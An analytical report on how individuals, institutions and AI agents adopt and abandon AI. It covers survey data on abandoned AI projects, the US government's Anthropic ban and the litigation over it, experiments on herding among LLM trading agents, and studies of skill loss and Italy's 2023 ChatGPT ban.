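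Sometimes one organization makes the choice for many others. In a late-2024 S&P Global survey of 589 people, 26% had access to AI assistants or agents built into software they already used. Their employers may never have compared AI products, and a software vendor can bring the same assistant to thousands of companies with a single update. Regulators can bind an entire industry, and a liability insurer could have a similar effect on its customers by refusing to cover claims decisions made with AI, even if those customers had no complaints about their own systems.

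### Did 42% of companies abandon AI?

The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% between two rounds of data that S&P Global collected, the first in November and December 2023 and the second in October and November 2024. News reports often date these figures a year too late, to 2024 and 2025. The news outlet SAN does so, and *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, June 2025) describes a rise from 17% in 2024 to 42% "so far this year." S&P Global had already published the 42% figure by January 13, 2025.

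In each survey, the researchers asked about 1,000 respondents what percentage of their organization's AI "proof of concept" projects (trials to find out whether an idea can work) were abandoned before production. The 42% is therefore the share of companies where one employee estimated that the company had dropped most of these trials. It doesn't measure how many companies stopped using AI that their staff relied on.

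A company can drop most of its AI trials and still use more AI than before. If it tries four projects one year and drops one, it gains three working systems. If it tries twenty the next year and drops twelve, it gains eight more, but now counts as having abandoned most of its AI initiatives. Between the two surveys, the share of organizations that had adopted generative AI in at least some departments rose from 41% to 60%.

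The rise from 17% to 42% may also exaggerate how much the typical company changed, because these figures count only companies that dropped more than half of their trials. If every company dropped 45% of its trials one year and 55% the next, the share of companies dropping most of their trials would jump from zero to 100%. In the second survey, the average company dropped 46% of its trials.

The closest 2026 figure is from S&P Global (2026), which reports that organizations had terminated 26% of their AI initiatives on average. This is a share of initiatives rather than of companies, and it isn't limited to trials, so the two figures don't show that abandonment fell from 42% to 26%.

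Energy companies had terminated 34% of the projects they had begun in the past year, including 9% that they shut down after deployment. Only that 9% counts as abandoning something already in use. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) reports that many AI initiatives are stuck in limited deployment, although companies regard most projects as delivering value.

### Were the reversals of 2026 connected?

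In May 2026, Starbucks withdrew an AI inventory tool after about nine months. Workers had complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk and sometimes failed to recognize other products, SAN reports. According to the Indian newspaper Financial Express, Ford said in 2026 that it had rehired 300 veteran quality inspectors because AI cameras for finding vehicle defects hadn't met its standards.

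These look like separate corrections. One company used cameras to spot defects in cars, while Starbucks needed its tool to recognize milk, so one system's failure was little evidence about the other. Each company had its own evidence of poor performance, and neither report suggests that one decision influenced the other.

Fast-food chains are a better test of imitation because they compete directly and tried AI for the same task. TechTarget's *AI deployments gone wrong* describes how McDonald's tested automated order-taking with IBM at about 100 restaurants, had trouble with dialects and accuracy, and stopped in July 2024. Taco Bell's system had similar trouble and once accepted an order for 18,000 cups of water. But Taco Bell's owner, Yum! Brands, didn't follow McDonald's in stopping. In March 2025, it announced a partnership with Nvidia to deploy more AI order-taking, and its systems have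 since spread to between 300 and 500 locations. McDonald's itself dropped only the IBM system and kept exploring AI voice ordering.

Companies that adopted AI at about the same time can still drop it together without copying each other. S&P Global links rising failure rates to pressure to deliver generative AI projects quickly. If executives rush into AI because their rivals have, many of them may discover problems a year later, each from their own company's experience.

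A few famous reversals don't show that abandonment is increasing. Suppose 10,000 large companies each use ten AI systems and drop 5% of them every year. That would be 5,000 reversals a year, or nearly 100 a week, so a journalist could find several striking examples in any month.

Some people in the industry regard rollbacks as ordinary experimentation. Karin Klein of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta compares them to falling off a bike while learning to ride, according to SAN. Kanakalata Narayanan of Ascendion, a technology services company, told Financial Express that companies were retreating "not from AI but from unmeasured AI." Both work for businesses that benefit when companies keep investing in technology, but surveys also suggest that companies are not retreating from AI overall. In a survey of 1,303 people between January and April 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 85% of business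 function leaders planned to spend more on AI that year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) also reports that organizations are deepening their use of AI.

Some cases fit this view better than others. McDonald's ended a limited test when the system wasn't accurate enough. Amazon likewise gave up an AI recruiting tool, which penalized résumés containing the word "women's", before fully deploying it. But Starbucks had put its tool in stores across North America, and Ford had to bring back experienced people to do work that its cameras couldn't.

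The property company Zillow is even harder to describe as running a routine experiment. It used an AI pricing model to buy homes, overvalued many of them, and lost more than $500 million before it closed the home-buying business in 2021 and cut a quarter of its workforce. A company running an ordinary experiment limits its possible losses and keeps its old method available until the new one works.

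### When an order ends use

The US government stopped using Anthropic's AI for reasons that had little to do with its users' experience. On February 27, 2026, shortly before many consumers moved from ChatGPT to Claude, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

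Federal adoption had also depended on a few central decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a single agreement in August 2025 made Claude available to all three branches of government. The government didn't dispute that its agencies had given Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage limits. Three days before the ban, Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities."

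Courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons gave the government a legitimate reason to doubt Claude's reliability. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. In Washington, the majority of an appeals court panel reasoned that a defense system that relied on Claude might not act as expected, because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

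Even if the panel is right, the concern came from the supplier's policy, not from many errors at once that lowered users' trust. An office that used Claude only to summarize documents still had to stop.

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9 because the government had acted under two different laws. Lin ruled for the company on March 26, but on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the Defense Department's separate designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that, for the time being, other agencies could keep working with Anthropic, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

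The final rulings were similarly split. On August 27, Lin held that the governmentwide ban and the designation under one law were illegal. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote that law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish a US company for openly building safety restrictions into its products.

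On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

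The surviving designation affects many companies outside the dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement, despite the permanent injunction in California. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors may have to find out where they or their subcontractors use Anthropic's products for government work, report that use, and stop it if the department tells them to. A contractor could have to stop using Claude on a project even if its engineers think it is the best tool.

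After the order, agencies across the government began to halt their use of Claude, but some took no action, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. In early March, the Pentagon declined to comment on whether it was still using Claude, including in the war with Iran, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government continued to use its dedicated version of Claude after the designation. By the summer, agencies were reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

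A court can lift a ban in a day, but this only allows agencies to return. An agency that has signed a contract with another supplier and retrained its staff may not think it worth switching back.

Several governments can also issue similar orders within a short time. In early 2025, soon after a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular worldwide, Italy's privacy regulator moved to block it, and Taiwan, Australia and several US states barred it from government devices or systems. They shared a concern about data reaching China, which could have led each of them to act separately. Some officials may have taken earlier bans as evidence of danger, or feared being blamed if data leaked after other governments had acted. The dates alone don't show which of these reasons mattered. Most of the orders applied only to official use, so an Australian civil servant could still use DeepSeek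 on a personal phone.

If one company controls the whole system, an order in one place can lead it to withdraw service much more widely. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States but continued to operate on city streets, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

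California had no power to stop rides in other states, but Waymo could stop them everywhere. A nationwide pause makes sense if the cars share software that might make the same mistake at a closure elsewhere. Passengers all lost the freeway service on the same day, whether or not they still trusted the cars.

### When staff don't follow the decision

Employees can keep using AI that their employer hasn't approved. In S&P Global's survey of 589 people, 19% reported having unsanctioned AI tools. This suggests that canceling an official assistant may not end reliance on AI, although the survey doesn't show how many people kept using a product after their employer dropped it. Claims handlers, for example, could copy policies into chatbots on their personal accounts, where the company can't see what they ask or whether they check the answers.

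Employees can also ignore AI that their employer wants them to use. In a separate survey, S&P Global found that 28% of organizations considered staff resistance a challenge, with the figure reaching 41% in education and training. A senior manager at a software company said that a significant number of people there didn't use AI in their coding and didn't want to add it to products.

Organizations with above-average project failure rates were 36% more likely than the whole sample to name staff resistance as a concern. Resistance may cause projects to fail, but working with a bad system can also make people resist the next one.

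Official records can therefore misstate how much reliance has changed. Suppose the insurer buys forty licenses but only twenty handlers use the assistant. After the company cancels it, ten of them carry on with their own chatbots. The company's records show a fall from forty users to none, but the number of people relying on AI has fallen from twenty to ten.

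## Do AI agents and trading algorithms herd?

Suppose the insurer replaces its forty claims handlers with forty copies of an AI agent, a program that can act as well as answer questions. Each copy relies on an outside AI service to read flood clauses, and one morning all forty stop using it. They may be herding, which means each copy stopped because it detected that others had. Or the withdrawn clause may be a common cause, if each copy ran the same test on it and got the same result.

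Most experiments on this question come from finance, where researchers often use "herding" for both. The agents in these experiments chose stocks, songs, words or opinions, and none had to decide whether to keep relying on another AI system.

### A trading game for people and AI

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested language models in a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System but don't speak for it.

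In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders act one at a time. Each can see the price and all earlier trades, and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each trader says whether they would buy, sell or pass on a good signal and on a bad one. Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. A trader who would make the same trade either way is in a cascade.

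In the first version, the price adjusts fully after every trade, so one purchase raises it from 50 to 70. A trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 50 and sell, while one with a good signal should value it at 84.5 and buy. Traders always do best to follow their own signals, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. Handlers choosing an AI assistant aren't protected from cascades by a price adjustment like this, since a popular assistant needn't cost more than an unpopular one.

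In the second version, the price moves slowly because whoever sets it thinks there is only a 15% chance that something has changed the asset's value, and so treats most trades as noise. Traders with signals know that something has changed it, so they can sometimes profit by following the crowd.

| | People | AI (average of four models) |
|---|---|---|
| First version: rational decisions | 46% | 61% |
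| First version: cascade trades | 19% | 9% |
| Second version: rational decisions | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: cascade trades | 12% | 0% |

These are the newest figures. An early draft by Hansen and Lee (2025) reported that AI made rational decisions 56% to 92% of the time, with a cascade rate of 0% to 5%, but it tested only three models. Both drafts give a cascade rate of about 20% for people, which fits only the first version of the game.

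The averages combine models that performed very differently. In the first version, 98% of Llama 3's decisions and 71% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were rational, compared with 38% of Nova Pro's and 37% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than people on this measure, mostly because they often followed one signal and didn't act on the other. All four models are now well out of date.

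People didn't herd much either. Hansen and Lee estimate that people followed the crowd regardless of their signal in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second. The AI agents never did, and all their cascade trades went against the crowd.

### Why the models ignored the crowd

In one round of the second version, four traders had bought, one had sold and one had passed, which put the price at 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would have sold on a bad signal. Those values are right for a trader who has seen no other trades. Given the earlier trades, they should have been 96 and 83, both above the price, so Claude should have bought with either signal.

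The models used this kind of calculation in their written explanations for nearly two-thirds of decisions. It also explains the trades against the crowd. After heavy selling had pushed the price down to about 16, one agent was ready to buy even on a bad signal, because 30 is more than 16. But the selling was strong evidence that the asset was worthless.

The models therefore avoided herding mainly by ignoring other traders, which cost them money. In the second version, following the crowd was the most profitable choice in 37% of their decisions, but they never did so.

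Telling the models to act as rational agents who use all available information to maximize their payoff made little difference. Hansen and Lee then told them when theory favored herding. With this help, the models herded in 47% of their decisions in the second version, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Herding was the best choice in 82% of decisions, up from 37%, probably because each agent that followed the crowd gave the next one more reason to do so.

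Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets. Agents that herded when it was optimal usually brought the price to its true value faster than ordinary AI agents. But occasionally they followed a wrong early signal, and the price ended up almost as far from the true value as possible. A bank that tunes its agents for profit might accept this risk, since each agent does better on average.

More recent models may also learn more from other traders without help. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave each of three AI traders part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question and let them trade on it. The traders had to infer what the others knew from price movements. The median market probability of the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier kinds of puzzle, but only 0.5 in the hardest kind. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than older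 models on all but the hardest puzzles. An agent that can learn from others' trades has more reason to follow them, so newer models may herd even though those in Hansen and Lee's experiment did not.

### Simulated investors and viral stocks

People tend to buy stocks that suddenly attract attention. *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026) simulated 252 trading days with AI investors and found that they bought 45% less when a stock went viral. Five of the six investor personalities bought less. The sixth, which was supposed to chase whatever was popular, hardly changed its behavior.

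Garcia's explanation is that language models learn more from advice about how people should invest than from descriptions of how they actually invest. Trading costs may also be a reason, because they rose when a stock went viral. The popularity-chasing investors mentioned this increase in 61% of their explanations for holding back.

Five kinds of simulated investor backed away from the same stocks in response to the same event, so they weren't independent, even if their skepticism was sensible.

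### Where AI agents do conform

Other 2026 experiments found strong conformity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts for 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and some of those also saw the most popular songs listed first.

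Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations among agents who saw the counts with its share among agents who did not. When agents saw only the counts, the average difference was about nine times as large as in the original human experiment, and when popular songs also came first, it was about four times as large. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw counts, listeners gradually returned toward the songs that people liked independently, but the AI groups showed no consistent return.

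Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less than other models, and so did models with higher scores on a general test of ability. GPT-5 came close to the human result when popular songs appeared first. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to the music and could sample as many songs as they liked.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested newer models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model was asked 100 times to fill in a missing word in a sentence, then given a choice of words along with the answers of invented participants. When ten participants chose a word that the model sometimes produced on its own, that word's share of the model's answers rose by an average of 49 percentage points. With one participant, it rose by 22 points.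 When ten participants chose a word that the model had never produced, the word's share rose by 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's most common answer, but did not rise if its meaning was far from that answer. A plausible misreading of a flood clause could therefore spread among AI agents more easily than an absurd one.

Groups of AI agents can also get stuck. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions. At each step, one copy saw what all the others currently thought and then stated its own opinion. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted the formula

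*P* = ½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everybody does), β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. This is the same S-shaped curve as in Brock and Durlauf's model. A group can have two stable states only if β is greater than 1 and *h* is small enough.

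When β is 1.5 and *h* is 0.1, each copy in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 57% of the time. But a group that starts out almost entirely on the second opinion settles with about 88% of its members holding it.

De Marzo and colleagues also found hysteresis. In one test, they added 35 agents that always supported one side to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the added agents left. On a question about renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily. Fifty copies of one model lack the individual differences that helped prevent hysteresis in Biswas's full simulation.

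### Why the results conflict

The models' ability can't be the main reason the two studies' results differ. Stronger models herded less in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, but Hansen and Lee's models were mostly weaker than those and didn't herd at all.

The tasks differed in ways that probably matter more. Hansen and Lee's agents knew exactly how accurate their signals were, so they could calculate a value without considering anyone else. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, likewise gave AI traders enough information to work out what an asset was worth, and prices stayed close to that value. There is no such calculation for the quality of a song. (Trading experiments don't all agree, however. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, report that AI agents in a simulated auction showed classic human patterns of behavior.)

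Buying a stock usually raises its price, which gives the next trader a reason not to follow. Agents recommending songs don't face rising prices. Agents that can read only four songs may also never learn that an unpopular one is better, whereas every trader in Hansen and Lee's game got a private signal.

Herding also depends on how agents learn about others' choices. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent almost never shared a post after seeing 2 of its 10 contacts share it, but did so far more often after seeing 20 of 100, the same proportion. Larger networks may therefore spread a choice more easily. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' stock ratings tended to follow the analysts' ratings they were shown, even when researchers had replaced these with false ones. Unlike a list of trades, which a model has to interpret, a rating states a conclusion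 directly.

Some agents herd because they are instructed to. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put four "herd followers" in a simulated market with two "influencers" who praised a stock. The price rose 10% above the stock's true value, then fell after the influencers changed their message. Lopez-Lira also found that agents keep following their instructions at a loss, so this result mostly shows that they are obedient. Such instructions don't always work, however. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that a disposition to herd made Qwen agents switch to the majority's trading style sooner but had little consistent effect on other models.

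### Acting alike without imitation

On October 1, 2026, five AI agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC at the same price in the same second, although none could communicate with the others. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment they were part of, in which 200 agents each got $100,000 in pretend money to trade at live market prices for seven days. The agents ran on four models and worked in groups of ten. Some groups could exchange messages or read one another's notes, and others were isolated.

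All 50 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 bought TSMC, including the ten that had no contact with anyone. On October 2, five of the ten isolated GPT-6.1 Sol agents sold shares in Micron, another chipmaker, within 21 minutes of one another, and each cited its own test.

Communication still seems to have made sales cluster more closely in time. In isolated groups, 14% to 53% of sales came within half an hour of another member's sale of the same stock. In the 16 groups that could communicate, 40% to 91% did, and each group's share was higher than that of the isolated group using the same model. But there was only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

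Fayaz and colleagues had a better test of short-term influence, because a queue determined which agents started early enough for others to see their messages that morning. Seeing a message made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse its wording. Seeing one had no detectable effect on that morning's trades, but the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

Trading rules spread more slowly. In one Opus group, all ten agents moved the price at which they would automatically sell TSMC to between $438 and $442 over two afternoons, and eight chose exactly $440. If the price had then fallen through that range, all ten could have sold almost at once. Some members of the group noticed the danger and staggered their selling prices.

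Copies of a model can also make the same mistake together. When Hansen and Lee changed the signal colors to red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

Liu's *AI and Financial Stability* raises a related objection to Hansen and Lee's reassuring result. Almost all the information available to AI is public, so it isn't clear what a private signal would be outside the laboratory. Agents that read the same news and interpret it the same way will trade together even if none copies another. Hansen and Lee accept that AI could make traders' signals more alike.

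Several findings suggest that this is a real concern:

- *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike in a simulated market, even after allowing for the part of their behavior that corrected prices. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Better models may therefore copy one another less and still trade together more, much as accurate models tend to share errors.
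- In *One Size Fits None* (2026), language models gave different clients similar investment portfolios, and letting the models search the web tended to make the portfolios more alike.
- *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studied trading agents that couldn't communicate but retrieved some of the same documents. Its title calls the result herding, though shared documents are a common cause.

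Traders that use the same model can still take opposite sides of a trade. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded cryptocurrency tokens with real money. They all used one Qwen model and didn't communicate. They sometimes rushed toward the same token, but 93% of trades happened within five-minute periods when other agents were trading that token in the opposite direction. Owners could adjust their agents' strategies, which probably helped make their trades differ.

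### How one sale can force another

The agents in Fayaz and colleagues' experiment traded pretend money, so their sales couldn't push prices down. In August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares with similar statistical models lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Its sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold to limit their losses, which moved prices further.

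If this explanation is right, similar holdings and similar rules for cutting losses were enough to make the funds sell together, even if none of them watched the others or believed that the first seller knew something. A test for imitation the week before could have found no sign of it in any of the funds.

Investors who withdraw early from an investment fund may impose losses on those who stay. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI investor in this situation. Investors that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method, withdrew too often when the fund's assets might default. Investors based on language models had more varied beliefs, so they coordinated less and were harder to predict.

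Financial regulators have been more concerned about shared models than about imitation. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, said in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated, according to the 2025 version of Hansen and Lee's paper. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee pointed to market concentration in 2025. If a few companies supply most of the models, one fault can affect many traders. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions among bodies with similar concerns. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents follow one another and left the effects of shared models to other research, so their experiment doesn't settle whether these concerns are justified.

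### Persons, institutions and algorithms compared

For people and institutions, "leaving" in this table means giving up an AI system. For algorithms, it means selling a stock, because nobody has yet tested when AI agents stop relying on another AI. "Observed" means that at least one experiment, survey or real case supports the entry, though it may not always hold.

| | Persons | Institutions | Algorithms |
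|---|---|---|---|
| What they observe | Errors they check for or hear about, and colleagues' visible use (observed) | Trial results, costs and rivals' choices (observed) | Only what their input contains, which may include others' actions (observed) |
| How they update | Often slowly, and partly from one task or system to another (observed) | At project reviews and contract renewals (inferred) | By recalculating from new input; a new version can change every copy (inferred) |
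| What makes them leave | Visible errors, or anger at the company (observed) | Poor results, legal risk or an order (observed) | A signal or preset threshold (observed) |
| How fast they leave | Within days in the ChatGPT boycott (observed) | From the day of an order to many months (observed) | Within minutes of one another (observed); within seconds if they share a threshold (inferred) |
| How many decisions move at once | One, unless people copy one another or share a cause (inferred) | Official use by everyone under one authority (observed) | Potentially every copy with the same model and input (inferred) |

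## What happens when people who depend on an AI suddenly lose it?

Suppose an insurer gets 200 questions a day about what its policies cover. Before it had an AI assistant, forty claims handlers each answered five a day. With the assistant, thirty handlers can manage, so the insurer doesn't replace the ten who leave over the following year. By the end of that year, the remaining thirty are out of practice, and each could answer only four questions a day without the assistant. If the assistant then disappears, the office can answer only 120 questions a day, when it could still have answered all 200 if it had never adopted the assistant.

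Dependency, in this sense, means that people who stop using an AI end up worse off than if they had never started. An AI can be very useful without creating dependency. If all forty handlers had stayed and could still answer five questions a day each, losing the assistant would only put the office back where it began.

Dependency can also keep people using an AI after their trust in it falls. If bad news lowers a handler's estimate of the assistant's accuracy to 65%, she should stop using it if she gets 70% of questions right alone, but keep using it if her own accuracy has slipped to 60%. Dependency therefore makes people less likely to abandon an AI by choice, but it also makes an outage or a ban more harmful to them.

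### A model of skill loss in financial markets

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market where investment managers choose between AI and human judgment. The danger in the model depends on four quantities:

- φ is the share of managers who use AI.
- ρ measures how much the AI systems' signals have in common. Each signal is the asset's true value plus an error, part of which is the same for every AI. The separate parts cancel out across many managers, but the shared part doesn't. (If the two kinds of error are equally large, any two AI users' errors have a correlation of ρ².)
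- β is the strength of feedback from prices to real values. If β is 0.28 and an asset's price is $10 below its value, the value falls by $2.80 in the next period, perhaps because lenders charge a company more when its shares fall. An AI that predicted a low value then looks more accurate than it was.
- λ′ is price impact, or how far a given amount of trading moves the price.

Meng and Chen combine these into a single number,

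*r* = φρβ / λ′,

and multiply extreme losses by 1/(1 − *r*). Suppose a shared error causes a loss of $100 million. If *r* is 0.15, feedback adds $15 million, then 15% of that, and so on. The total is $100 million / 0.85, or about $118 million. If *r* is 0.35, the total is $100 million / 0.65, or about $154 million. Without feedback, *r* is zero and the loss stays at $100 million.

Because price impact is in the formula's denominator, *r* rises when each trade moves the price less, although feedback from prices should then be weaker. Meng and Chen describe falling price impact as a loss of market depth, but they also define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a fall in price impact would mean a deeper market.

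The model represents a loss of skill as an increase in the variance of human error. If *d* is the weight a manager puts on AI, from 0 to 1, this variance grows by a factor of 1 + κ*d* each period, where κ is the rate of skill loss. Meng and Chen set κ at 0.02 in their simulation, so complete reliance on AI would double the variance in 35 periods. The simulation has about 252 periods a year, one for each trading day. If κ applies to each trading day, the variance would double in seven weeks, which seems very fast for experienced professionals.

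This decline creates hysteresis because it makes the alternative to AI worse. Suppose a fund's own analysts are worth 3 points more to its manager than AI is. She risks her career if she departs from what other managers do and performs badly, so she switches to AI once that risk exceeds 3 points. A few years later, her analysts have lost so much skill that they are worth only 1 point more than AI, and she will go back to them only if the career risk falls below 1. At a risk of 2, a fund that never switched keeps relying on its analysts, while an otherwise identical fund that did switch stays with AI.

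Meng and Chen claim to prove that models of this type can't produce hysteresis without skill loss or some other lasting change in the managers. This appears to be wrong, because their model has two stable states over a range of career risks, one with low AI use and one with high use. That can be enough to stop a group from returning to its earlier state, as with the tipping condition for unchecked use of AI. Skill loss makes returning even harder.

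In their simulation of 500 institutions, the move toward AI took about eight years and the return took more than 15.

### How good is the evidence for the model?

Meng and Chen mainly use the quarterly reports that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They collected data on 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. Their main tests leave out managers with less than $500 million. The tests also stop at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, so they provide little evidence about language models.

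Portfolios did become more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where 0 means two managers hold nothing in common and 1 means they hold the same assets in the same proportions. But the reports don't record who used AI, so Meng and Chen infer its spread partly from words in SEC filings. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in 196 filings in 2013 and in at least 10,000 a year from 2021. Those counts cover every kind of company that files with the SEC, and a company can mention AI because it fears the technology or wants to impress investors.

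Portfolios could also have become more alike for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the growth of a few very large technology companies. To separate the effect of AI from these other causes, Meng and Chen use an instrument, which is a variable that should affect portfolio similarity only through its effect on AI use. For each manager, they take the share of the 2013–2015 portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held securities, which they treat as a sign of openness to technology. They then multiply this share by the average similarity of other managers' portfolios in a given quarter.

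Both parts of this instrument measure how much managers' holdings overlap. A manager who already held the most popular shares could come to resemble other managers more closely without using AI. Meng and Chen adjust for fund size, index investing and holdings of very large companies, and the instrument still worked among managers who did no index investing. However, they interpret its main strength test as showing that it predicts portfolio similarity, when it also needs to predict AI use. They call their causal evidence suggestive.

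The inputs to *r* are weaker still:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI share, φ | 0.70 | Trends in portfolio similarity |
| Shared signals, ρ | 0.60 | Returns of supposed AI users differ less from one another |
| Feedback, β | 0.28 | How long prices stay away from estimated values |
| Skill loss, κ | 0.02 | Earlier research on how people lose skills |

The first estimate is circular because it measures AI use by the growing similarity that AI use is supposed to explain. The third could reflect investors gradually learning an asset's value, as Meng and Chen acknowledge. The first three values multiply to 0.118, so *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35 only if price impact is between about 0.34 and 0.78. The range of 1.18 to 1.54 is therefore what could happen under the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed AI making market losses 18% to 54% larger.

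### Italy's month without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy on March 31, 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that the service violated privacy law. Access returned on April 28. The ban came without warning and wasn't a response to ChatGPT's economic effects, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people abroad who kept the service.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Output here means the chance that a developer released a new version of some software on a given day, which is normally only 2.4%. The drop applies only to developers who listed an employer or other organization. Broader measures of their activity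 showed no significant change, and releases soon recovered.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) later replaced that paper. It compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on output overall, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems in code. Users with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving inexperienced programmers faulty code whose errors they couldn't easily find, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT was just a distraction.

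Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

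The length of the study period can't fully explain why the two teams' results differ. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effects on software projects, but they found a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, which includes the days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The estimated falls in the second and third weeks of the ban were too small to distinguish from chance. The teams also defined inexperience differently and chose different comparison countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much they did. The evidence suggests that the ban caused a modest disruption at most, and doesn't settle whether it hurt novices.

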